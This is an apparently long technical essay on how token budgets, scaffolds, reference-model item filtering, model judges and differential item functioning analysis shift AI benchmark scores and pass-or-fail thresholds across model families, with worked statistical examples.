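The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking tasks and records or estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time and because the best models succeed so often without it that their horizons can't be calculated. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time once the cap was removed.

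AISI's *More compute, more capability* repeats the estimates with larger budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. The tokens a task requires grow roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

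A fixed cap also lowers some models' scores more than others. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Suppose an older model, which the developer considers safe, succeeds on 30% of tasks at any budget of 2.5 million tokens or more. A new model succeeds on 28% at 2.5 million and 50% at 50 million. If a safeguard gate uses the smaller cap, the new model looks slightly less capable than the older one.

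A curve of score against budget would show this. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound, and if it has flattened, more tokens probably won't help. Readers can also look up the score at the budget they care about. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points. At that rate, this model would gain about 5.4 points per doubling and cross a 20% threshold at around 14 million tokens, which an evaluator couldn't estimate from either score alone.

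METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, says in a review of capability metrics that one score is enough where the curve of score against inference budget is flat. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model that AISI ran levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. METR also warns that the curve depends on what the agent knows about its budget. An agent that expects to work for a week will plan differently from one that expects a day, so cutting a long run short doesn't always show how the agent would do under a small budget.

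Measuring full curves takes a lot of compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to nearly 27 billion in total. Twenty runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but it remained hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time, and safeguard gates often depend on those tasks.

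The effect of a step limit depends on the scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 38 requests per task with Nanobot, compared with 9 to 15 in the other six scaffolds. On 85 tasks it made more than 40 requests with Nanobot, and 51 of those runs ended with a score of at least 80%. A cap of 40 steps would have interrupted all of these runs and none of the model's runs in the other scaffolds. Time limits have a similar flaw, because scores under them depend partly on server speed.

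### Identical conditions and equal effort

Giving every system the same scaffold, prompts and budget can still favour the reference system if those conditions suit it best. The comparison is easy to repeat, but its result holds only for those conditions. Li and colleagues had an AI system improve the Claude Code scaffold over four rounds while another model, LongCat-2.0, worked in it. When both models were then tested under identical conditions on further tasks of the same kind, the improved scaffold added 0.06 to LongCat's average score but only 0.03 to that of GPT-5.5, which had not been used in the tuning.

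The alternative is to put equal elicitation effort into each system. An evaluator might spend 20 hours of an engineer's time on each system, or try the same seven scaffolds with each one on practice tasks, and then use each system's best setup on the real test. As with fine-tuning before a test, the reference system must get the same treatment. The practice tasks must also be separate from the test. Otherwise the evaluator will tend to pick a setup that scored well by chance, and the reported score will be too high.

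Using each developer's own scaffold doesn't guarantee equal effort, because a large company may have spent years on its scaffold and a small one a few weeks. An equal budget can mean equal tokens or equal spending. At the prices Yao and colleagues list, a million output tokens cost $20 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.28 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same token cap allows about 70 times as much spending on output for GPT-5.6 Sol.

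The right scaffold and budget depend on the decision the test will inform. A hospital that has already built its software around one scaffold should test every candidate in that scaffold. A hospital that can still choose its scaffold should put equal effort into each candidate, and compare them at equal cost if money is the constraint. At a safeguard gate, treating models equally matters less than whether the evaluator has tried as hard as a capable attacker would. If two models each get a day of prompting and 2.5 million tokens, the test may still underestimate both.

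## How items and graders chosen with reference models shift scores

Even with a suitable scaffold and a generous budget, a system's score depends on how the questions were chosen and the answers graded. Evaluators often use existing models to find hard questions, shorten long tests and grade answers. Those models affect the test before any new system takes it, though not always in their favour.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

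When models score close to 100% on a test, its designers can make it harder by running a strong model on the questions and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the designers keep the 200 it failed. If it gives the same answers again, it scores zero. A closely related model that also answered 800 correctly, but failed 150 of the same questions, scores 25%. A third model that answered 800 correctly, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, scores about 80%.

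Filtering therefore lowers the scores of the model used to filter and of related models. If that model is also the reference system, its low score on the filtered test makes the threshold too low for other systems. A qualification gate will then admit weaker systems, and a harmless newcomer will look more capable than the safe reference at a safeguard gate. False rejections arise when the filtering model is related to the newcomer instead. They can also arise when the threshold comes from human scores, because people don't make the same mistakes as the filtering model.

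Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the penalty with 18 language models and four tests of language understanding and common sense. Their filtering method works roughly like this:

1. Train the filtering model briefly on some practice questions, then record its internal representation of every question.
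2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, each with a different random part of the practice data.
3. Remove the test questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few practice questions.

Separately trained versions of all 18 models then answered the remaining questions. On MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After the strongest model did the filtering, none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing. When its own base model did the filtering, a model never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

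These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the penalty was for sharing a base model, which is the closest possible relationship. The penalty probably extends to less closely related models, though. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that models' errors generally correlate across a wide range of benchmarks, which they attribute to shared components, overlapping training data and distillation.

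Filtering can also make a test a worse measure overall. Phang and colleagues found that when stronger models did the filtering, the five people who had labelled each MNLI question agreed less on the questions that remained. Some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. The ranking of models unrelated to the filter also became unstable, partly because all the MNLI scores now lay within about 10 points of one another.

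The same penalty seems to appear when people write questions to fool a particular model. In two rounds of a test called ANLI, writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which later scored well below chance on their questions, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is more limited because few such tests exist. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which might spread the penalty more evenly. This would take more compute and wouldn't remove the ambiguous questions.

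*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, it takes the three strongest models from the previous one and excludes every question that all three answer correctly. It bases its measure of true ability on the remaining questions.

If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, each will score only about 59% on the questions that at least one of them failed. An equally capable newcomer whose mistakes are also unrelated will still score 80%. Real models share many mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. The study adjusts for how hard each question is, but this doesn't undo the effect of choosing questions by these three models' failures, so the study probably rates the three somewhat too low compared with newcomers.

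Designers can also use models to look for faulty questions. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six models of increasing strength 20 times each on every question and flagged questions on which stronger models did unexpectedly worse. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they flagged 3.8% of questions with a set of Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-distilled models. On MMLU, the rate stayed between 27% and 32% whichever models they used. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to inspect a question. A designer who deleted every flagged question would get a different GSM8K from each set of models, and the flagging rates don't show which systems each version would favour.

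### Short tests chosen from known models' answers

Running a full benchmark on a large model is expensive, so evaluators sometimes test a new model on a few dozen questions and predict its full score. They start with models that have answered every question, look for a small set of questions that predicts those models' totals, and fit a formula to the results. The prediction is reliable only if the new model's answers follow the same pattern as the earlier models' answers.

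Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks. They had at least 84 models per benchmark and used 50 questions for each new model. In one condition, they drew the known and new models at random from the same pool. In the other, the known models were the weaker half of the pool and the new models were the top 30%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for three of the methods.

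| Method | New models from the same pool | New models stronger than the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with a fitted formula | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Prediction corrected by its errors on the 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that did best on familiar models therefore had almost three times the error of a plain average on stronger models. The corrected prediction lost less accuracy. It uses other models' answers to predict how the new model would do on the questions it hasn't answered, then adjusts for the error in such predictions on the 50 questions it did answer.

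These averages count an error of +10 and an error of −10 as equally bad, so they don't show whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low. But the fitted formula comes from ridge regression, which pulls predictions towards the average of the known models, so it probably underestimates stronger models more often than it overestimates them. If so, a new model whose true score is 90% might get a predicted score of 77%, which could cause a false rejection at a qualification gate or a missed capability at a safeguard gate.

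Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the errors were larger for models unlike the known ones. They measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If both answer 80% correctly, they will agree on 68% of questions by chance, so if they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, less similar models had larger errors.

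However, this measure partly reflects strength. A model that scores 90% can agree with one that scores 50% on at most 60% of questions, so their similarity can't exceed 0.2, even if the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that an unusual build causes the errors.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) better separate the effect of higher capability from that of an unfamiliar developer. Their best method used 30 known models to choose a tenth of each benchmark's questions, and its average error on new models from the same pool was 1.5 points. The error rose to 10.5 points when the known models came from the weaker half and the new models from the top 30%. But when they left one developer's models out of the known set and tested on those,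 the error stayed at 1.5 points. An older method's error was 4.2 points on the unfamiliar family instead of 3.4, though that difference could be chance.

So the evidence suggests that testing a system stronger than the reference models is riskier than testing one from an unfamiliar family. But the families that Bowyer and colleagues left out, such as Llama and Qwen, are fairly conventional language models, so a system with a very unusual design could still do worse. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, warns that its method of choosing questions may work less well for a family missing from its reference set, and provides a way to repeat the selection with other models.

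Choosing questions at random avoids tailoring them to the known models, and it often reduces accuracy only slightly. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) found that random questions predicted performance as well as some more elaborate selections. But a short random test can still put a new model at a greater disadvantage if it is unrelated to the reference model. If the sample happens to contain questions that are hard for the reference model, its score falls, and so does a threshold based on that score. This offsets the lower score of a related model that has trouble with the same questions. If the questions are hard for the new model but not for the reference, the threshold doesn't fall, and the new model may be wrongly rejected.

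The error model of Ling and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the difference. Suppose the full test has N questions and the short test has k. Two models have the same score on the full test, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The gap between their scores on the short test then has a standard deviation of

σ√[2(1 − ρ)(N − k) / (k(N − 1))]

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's marks on single questions, or 0.433 for a model that answers 75% correctly. With 100 questions out of 1,000, the gap has a standard deviation of 3.7 points if ρ is 0.6 and 5.5 points if ρ is 0.1. With a threshold five points below the reference's score on the same 100 questions, a newcomer with similar errors fails about 9% of the time and one with dissimilar errors about 18%, although both are exactly as good as the reference.

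A new system is as likely to gain as to lose from the draw of questions for a short test. Once the questions are drawn, they shift the scores of all similar systems in the same direction until someone changes them.

### When a model judges the answers

Language models also grade free-form answers that no program can check against a key. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives a judge model a harder task, showing it two full transcripts that both have the correct answer and asking which came from the more capable model. It then uses reference models of known ability to convert many such verdicts into a score. Across 16 newer models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assigning each model the references' average ability.

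The result depends on which models serve as references. Removing the stronger references worsened the predictions considerably more than removing the weaker ones, probably because a judge needs a strong reference to compare a strong evaluated model with. In science, predictions also got worse as the time between the references and the evaluated models increased. This happened whether the evaluated models were older or newer than the references, so the greater strength of newer models can't be the whole explanation.

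The clearest example of a new kind of model being scored too low dates from early 2025, when the first widely tested reasoning models arrived. These models write out long working before they answer, which the reference models from late 2024 did not do. In mathematics, the judges placed five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the simplest version of such a scale, placing a model two units too low reduces its estimated chance of solving a problem from 50% to 12%. The average squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

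Hiding the reasoning from the judges cut the error to 3.37, but with so few models that drop could be due to chance. The reasoning models were also much better at mathematics, so part of the error may come from their greater ability. In later periods, though, the judges did about equally well no matter how far a new model's ability exceeded the references'. The method also worked for six closed models in coding, so a change of developer doesn't always make it fail.

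A judge can reward writing style instead of ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes a physics question that two models answered correctly. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer because it included a derivation, and missed a mistake in the explanation. Such a judge will favour models that show their working over equally capable models that answer briefly.

A model judge may also favour models that resemble it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judges tend to do this, and count it among the reasons not to rely on them. Evaluators often choose the judge from the reference models, as in the transcript study, so such a preference would usually put a new, differently trained model at a disadvantage. Excluding cases where a judge assessed its own work did not change that study's results, which is mildly reassuring about self-preference but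 doesn't rule out a preference for closely related models.

Strictness is a separate problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate how hateful online comments were, using this equation for the choice between one rating and the next one down:

log-odds of the higher rating = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, α is the severity of the rater, and τ is specific to each step between ratings. The nine models differed in severity, and in a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe.

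In grading, θ would be the quality of an answer. A severe grader does not particularly disadvantage a new system if the same grader also marked the reference model, but an evaluator who upgrades the grader without regrading the reference model's answers may hold new systems to a stricter standard.

A grader's preference for one build would add another term to the equation, and even a small one could matter. If a grader accepts 75% of the reference model's answers, a bias of 0.3 logits against an equally good new system lowers its acceptance rate to 69%, the same loss as in the example with the 70% pass mark.

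An evaluator can separate preference from quality by having graders from both families mark the same answers. Suppose grader A gives family A 80 points and family B 70, while grader B gives them 74 and 76. Grader A puts family A ten points ahead and grader B puts it two points behind, so they disagree about the gap by 12 points. A real difference in quality would change both graders' gaps equally, and a grader's general strictness would lower both families' scores equally, so neither can explain the 12 points.

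This still doesn't show which grader is biased, or whether both are. To find out, the evaluator needs experts to mark a sample of answers from each family without knowing which model wrote them. If the experts accept both families' answers equally often and grader A doesn't, the evaluator should correct grader A's marks or replace that grader before setting the threshold.

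## Testing whether a threshold treats model families alike

Graders are only one part of a test that can favour the reference family. An evaluator can also check the questions themselves, one at a time, as examiners have done for decades with tests for people. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), a gap between groups of equal ability in the chance of answering a question correctly. For AI systems, the check goes like this:

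1. Sort the systems into groups, usually the reference family and one or more others.
2. Match systems from different groups on ability, normally by their total score.
3. For each question, compare how often the matched systems in each group get it right, and flag the questions with large gaps.
4. Recalculate the matching score without the flagged questions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list of flags stops changing.
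5. Work out how many pass decisions the flagged questions change.

The matching in step 2 is essential because a raw gap may reflect only a difference in ability. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* gives the example of a school maths test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On one question, 55% of the boys and 47% of the girls answered correctly, but the gap was negligible among pupils with similar total scores.

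The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results, because some way of sorting the systems will always produce a gap by chance. For language models, the obvious group is the family, meaning models that share training data, training methods and architecture. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families, so finding that a threshold treats five families alike is little evidence that it will treat a sixth the same way. If the threshold comes from human scores, the groups can be people and machines. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) uses the method to compare those two groups.

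### Item response theory

A total score counts every question equally, which makes it a crude measure for matching. Item response theory (IRT) estimates ability from which questions a system got right as well as how many. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Discrimination is how sharply the chance rises with ability. For a system one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies this formula to safety tests by counting safe responses as correct, points out another advantage: the ability estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different subsets of the questions.

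A question has DIF when its *a* or *b* differs between groups. If *a* is 1.2 for both groups and the question is half a unit harder for newcomers, their log-odds of a correct answer are 0.6 lower at every level of ability. If *a* differs, the gap changes with ability and can reverse.

### One question, worked through

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the most widely used method that doesn't need IRT. It divides the systems into strata with similar total scores and compares the groups within each stratum.

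Suppose one stratum has 100 systems from the reference family and 100 from other families. On a particular question, 60 of the reference systems and 45 of the others are right. The odds of a correct answer are 60 to 40 for the reference family and 45 to 55 for the rest, so the odds ratio is

(60 × 55) / (40 × 45) ≈ 1.83

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no gap. ETS, a large American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale called delta, which is symmetrical around zero:

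delta = −2.35 × ln(1.83) ≈ −1.4

The negative sign means the question favours the reference family. ETS treats a delta of less than 1 in either direction as negligible, 1 to 1.5 as moderate and more than 1.5 as large. Examiners can use a question with a moderate delta with caution, but should drop one with a large delta unless subject experts can justify it.

A real test has many strata. To combine them, the evaluator multiplies the reference family's correct answers by the other group's wrong answers in each stratum, divides by the number of systems there and adds up the results. The same sum with the roles swapped goes underneath. If 80 of 100 reference systems and 75 of 100 others are right in a second, higher-scoring stratum, the combined odds ratio is

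(3,300/200 + 2,000/200) / (1,800/200 + 1,500/200) ≈ 1.61

and delta is about −1.1, which is still moderate.

The procedure can miss a gap that reverses as ability rises, because the two directions cancel. Logistic regression handles this case better:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

Here β₂ is a constant gap and β₃ is the change in the gap as ability rises. When setting a threshold, the gap matters most among systems whose ability is close to that threshold, since a question that shows a gap only among very weak systems will rarely change whether a system passes.

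### Removing flagged questions from the matching score

Biased questions also distort the total score that the evaluator uses for matching. Suppose a reference system and a newcomer of equal ability take a 40-question test, and each has a 75% chance of answering any fair question correctly. Ten questions are biased against the newcomer, lowering its chance on those to 55%. It then averages 28 correct answers instead of 30.

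The evaluator therefore matches the newcomer with weaker reference systems that also average 28, or 70% per question. On the unfair questions, the newcomer scores 55% against their 70%, a delta of −1.5. The true figure, against a reference system of equal ability, is −2.1. On the 30 fair questions, the newcomer scores 75% against 70%, so it seems to have an advantage, with a delta of +0.6. Removing the ten unfair questions from the matching score corrects both errors.

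Real data are less tidy, and Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF*, caution that this refinement does not always give more accurate results. An evaluator who flags every gap that is significant at the 5% level will raise about 20 false alarms on a perfectly fair test of 400 questions. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when only around 5% of questions are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be due to chance. A stricter rule would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the biased questions.

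Even a real gap is only a reason to read the question, which may test something that belongs to the capability.

### From questions to pass decisions

To see how the flagged questions affect a threshold result, the evaluator adds up the gaps over the whole test. In the 40-question example, the ten unfair questions lower the newcomer's score by two correct answers on average. If the pass mark is 28, the reference system fails about 18% of the time and the equally capable newcomer about 42%. Gaps in opposite directions would largely cancel out, as in the earlier example from Lai and colleagues.

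A more direct check is to score every system twice, once on the full test and once without the flagged questions, and count the verdicts that change. The evaluator also has to recalculate the reference system's score and the threshold for the shorter test. Some verdicts will change just because the test is shorter, so the evaluator needs to compare this count with the number that change when the same number of questions is removed at random.

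### Five benchmarks and five families

Zheng and Yang made this kind of comparison in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (September 2026), though for rankings instead of thresholds. They used stored answers from thousands of open models, which they sorted by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. The benchmarks were MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

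Most of these models are versions that other people modified and uploaded, and one uploader may have posted several that are nearly identical. Zheng and Yang therefore kept the uploaders, whom they call owners, strictly apart:

1. They divided the owners into two halves, so that no owner's models appeared in both.
2. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities without using the family labels. They then measured how far each family departed from the others on each question at equal ability.
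3. They kept the 50% of questions with the smallest family differences, choosing them separately within each subject and level of difficulty. Weights preserved each subject's share of the score. They repeated the estimation and selection three times, each time estimating ability from the questions kept in the round before.
4. They scored the models in the other half on those questions, then swapped the halves.
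5. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

The table shows how the rankings changed. A near-tied pair is two models from different owners and families whose full scores differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Correlation between full and low-DIF rankings | Near-tied pairs that reversed, low-DIF questions | Near-tied pairs that reversed, random questions |
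|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | .915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | .930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | .948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | .900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switching order. But in four of the five benchmarks, the near-tied pairs switched far more often than shortening the test could explain.

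On WinoGrande, however, removing the worst questions changed the ranking no more than removing random ones, even though its questions did differ between families and the differences appeared in both halves of the owners. WinoGrande has only 1,267 questions, while the others have at least 5,761, so halving it probably adds enough noise to reverse many close pairs regardless of which questions are removed.

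Part of the effect is unrelated to family. In the same four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than under random questions. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families, and that difference is the better estimate of the effect of family.

No family gained or lost consistently. After the change, Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag. Zheng and Yang also did not find out what the high-DIF questions have in common. Two language models labelled 250 of these questions and 250 matched controls without being told which were which, and no type of content was reliably more common among the high-DIF questions.

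The size of the effect depends on the method used to estimate ability. With a more conventional IRT method, the excess fell from 24 points to 9 on MMLU and from 17 to 7.5 on BBH, though it remained clear on all four benchmarks. The families are also a rough grouping, since a heavily retrained Llama model can still have "Llama" in its name.

### Systems close to the line

The study set no threshold, but its reversals can be applied to one. Suppose the threshold is the reference system's score, and a new system from another family passes by half a point. On four of the five benchmarks, a different and equally defensible choice of questions would reverse the order of such a pair 31% to 47% of the time, and the new system would then fail.

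These reversals mean that the score gap is too small to support either verdict, so an evaluator should treat the result as undecided for a system this close to the threshold. The reversals don't show that the low-DIF test was right and the full test wrong. Zheng and Yang say explicitly that their selected questions are not a better measure of the capability.

Two models are less likely to swap ranks when the gap between their scores is larger. When Zheng and Yang included all pairs up to five points apart, 7% to 24% reversed in those four benchmarks, compared with 2% to 6% for random questions, and many of those pairs were much closer than five points. In the model families they give as examples, the average score moved by about two points at most. A margin of three points below the reference would cover an average shift of that size, though individual models can move further than their family's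 average. The large format and scaffold effects in earlier examples would far exceed that margin.

### Models that succeed on different questions

Some of these reversals come from differences between individual models. In the two-parameter formula, an abler system has a better chance on every question, which leaves no room for two models that are good at different things. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, add a term for this in a study from November 2026:

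log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − d

Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the question is, and *d* is the distance between the model and the question on a map that the method fits to the data. A model does better on questions close to it than its overall performance predicts.

They fitted the map to 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH questions, and found that questions with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", tended to lie close together. Two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B show why. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, the first got 109 right and the second 113. But the first was about 30 points ahead on questions where the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points ahead where it was C. If an evaluator drew a short test in which A was correct unusually often, the first model could pass and the second fail.

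For another two models, whose totals differed by 14 questions, Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each score came from doing better when particular answers were correct. Without that part of the score, one model rose hundreds of places in the ranking and the other fell hundreds. The grouping by correct answer was stronger when the evaluator scored the option's letter than when it scored the option's text. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to make each letter correct equally often and, where possible, score the text as well.

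Both Mistral versions belong to one family, so a test for differential item functioning (DIF) between families could average out the traits specific to each version. An evaluator with only one system from a new family can't tell from that system's answers whether a trait is common to the family or specific to the system.

### Which estimates carry over between groups

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, also from November 2026, compares translations of a test rather than model families. In both cases, it matters whether an evaluator can estimate a question's properties in one group and use them in another.

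The study fitted IRT separately to each language version of two benchmarks, using about 100 models for each. It then measured how similarly the questions ranked across languages, from 0 (chance) to 1 (the same order in every language). For maths word problems in 11 languages, the two-parameter version of IRT showed moderate agreement on how hard each question was (0.53), but only slight agreement on discrimination (0.19), which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones.

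On the translated MMLU, the half of the questions chosen by difficulty alone ranked new models in the same order as the full test (a median correlation of 1.00). Choosing by both difficulty and discrimination reduced the correlation to 0.83. Nobody has shown that discrimination is just as unstable between model families, but if it is, an evaluator who tries to remove a bias by weighting questions by their discrimination in the reference family could add another bias.

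The study also shows how to compare two groups without assuming equal ability. Its anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks changed least between languages. It used them to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested the remaining questions for DIF. The instability came from particular questions rather than from the language as a whole. An evaluator can do the same with two model families, provided the anchors are fair to both.

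### One cutoff for every family

Applying the same cutoff to every model can affect model families unevenly, even when nobody has shown that the measure is biased. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, had 20 models answer 452 two-option questions, then asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. The study is about confidence rather than capability. Its screen flags any model, whatever its family, as indiscriminately confident if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers.

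The four Gemini models kept between 86% and 96% of theirs, while three versions of GPT-5.4 kept between 52% and 69%. The 95% cutoff flags one Gemini model, and an 86% cutoff would flag all four. The Gemini models' high rates may reflect a real trait of the family, so the clustering doesn't show that the cutoff is unfair. But a small change in the cutoff would change the verdict on a whole family, which is a reason to also compare models within their family, as Cacioli recommends.

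The first version of this paper, from April 2026, reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. In November, Cacioli withdrew that result along with much else. R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software had recorded each refusal as a confident answer and then marked it wrong. An evaluator who finds one model family behaving very strangely should read the raw outputs before fitting any statistics.

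Even the corrected verdicts are fragile. On half of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. The Gemini model above the 95% line made only 24 errors, fewer than the 35 required by the screen to confirm such a verdict.

### When the test shifts every question

Comparing questions with one another cannot detect a bias that affects all of them equally. If the newcomer in the 40-question test has a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, instead of only ten of them, it averages 22 correct answers. The evaluator then matches it with reference systems that also average 22 and also have a 55% chance on each question, so every odds ratio is 1 and every delta is 0. The check finds no bias, even though the newcomer scores 20 percentage points lower than equally capable reference systems.

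IRT has the same blind spot. If a build makes every question harder by an amount *d*, then

a(θ − (b + d)) = a((θ − d) − b)

The left side describes a system facing harder questions and the right side describes a less capable system, but both sides predict exactly the same answers. Testing more questions or more systems won't tell us which description is true. Removing flagged questions won't help, because none are flagged. Briggs says the whole method assumes that at least some of the questions are fair. So when Zheng and Yang find no consistently favoured family, they can't rule out a prompt or scoring rule that lowers all of one family's scores.

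Some shifts that affect the whole test can still be detected. On the letter-only test described at the start, a system that knows 85 answers but writes a fifth of its answers in words scores 68. It loses credit even on very easy questions, which reference systems scoring 68 almost never miss, and it gets more of the hard ones right than they do. Suppose half the questions are easy and the new system knows 99% of those and 71% of the rest. After losing a fifth of these to the format, it scores 79% and 57%, where a reference system with the same total might score 95% and 41%. A DIF check would flag nearly every question, with the easy ones against the new system and the hard ones in its favour, and that pattern is a good reason to look at the format.

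Otherwise the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test. Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*, reviews studies of differential prediction, which measure whether a score predicts a later outcome, such as college performance, equally well for different groups. A hospital could do this for transcription software by having systems from both families transcribe the same consultations and having clinicians check the notes without knowing which system wrote them.

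Suppose reference-family systems that score 70 on the test produce 90% of their notes without a serious error, and that this share rises by half a percentage point with each extra point on the test. If systems from a new family also score 70 but produce 93% of their notes without a serious error, they perform as well as reference systems that score 76, so the test underrates them by about six points.

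The trial has to include newcomers that failed the threshold, or the hospital will never see the systems it is wrongly rejecting. The clinicians' judgements also have to be fair to both families. Chance could still hide a real shift. If the newcomers are less capable on average, those that score 70 are more likely to have been lucky, so they will do somewhat worse on the job than reference systems with the same score, even if the test is fair. Longer tests reduce this problem.

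If a trial is too expensive, the evaluator can change the suspected cause and test the same system again, as researchers have done with answer formats and scaffolds. This works for a uniform shift because the system's ability is the same in both runs, but it can identify only causes that someone thought to test.

### Few models and several abilities

The worked example had 200 systems with the same total score, which is more than most evaluations will have. The 95% interval for its odds ratio still runs from about 1.05 to 3.2, so the true effect could be negligible or large. With 20 systems in each group, of which 12 and 9 are right, the odds ratio is still 1.83 but the interval runs from 0.5 to 6.4. Asking one system the same question repeatedly doesn't increase the number of systems in the sample.

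IRT needs even more data, because it estimates properties of every question and every system together. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out, while AI evaluations have many more questions and far fewer models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution, for instance because they clustered. Model families are likely to produce such clusters.

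Zheng and Yang had enough models because thousands of people have uploaded modified versions of a few open ones. The first model of a new architecture is the only member of its group, so DIF analysis isn't possible. The developer's only options are then an outside trial or a change of format.

A test that measures several abilities can also look biased when it isn't. Suppose half the questions are on mathematics and half on law, and the new models are better at mathematics. Compared with other models that have the same total score, they will do better on the mathematics questions and worse on the law questions, so a DIF check may flag the whole test. Cai and colleagues find that model families differ skill by skill, so this will happen often.

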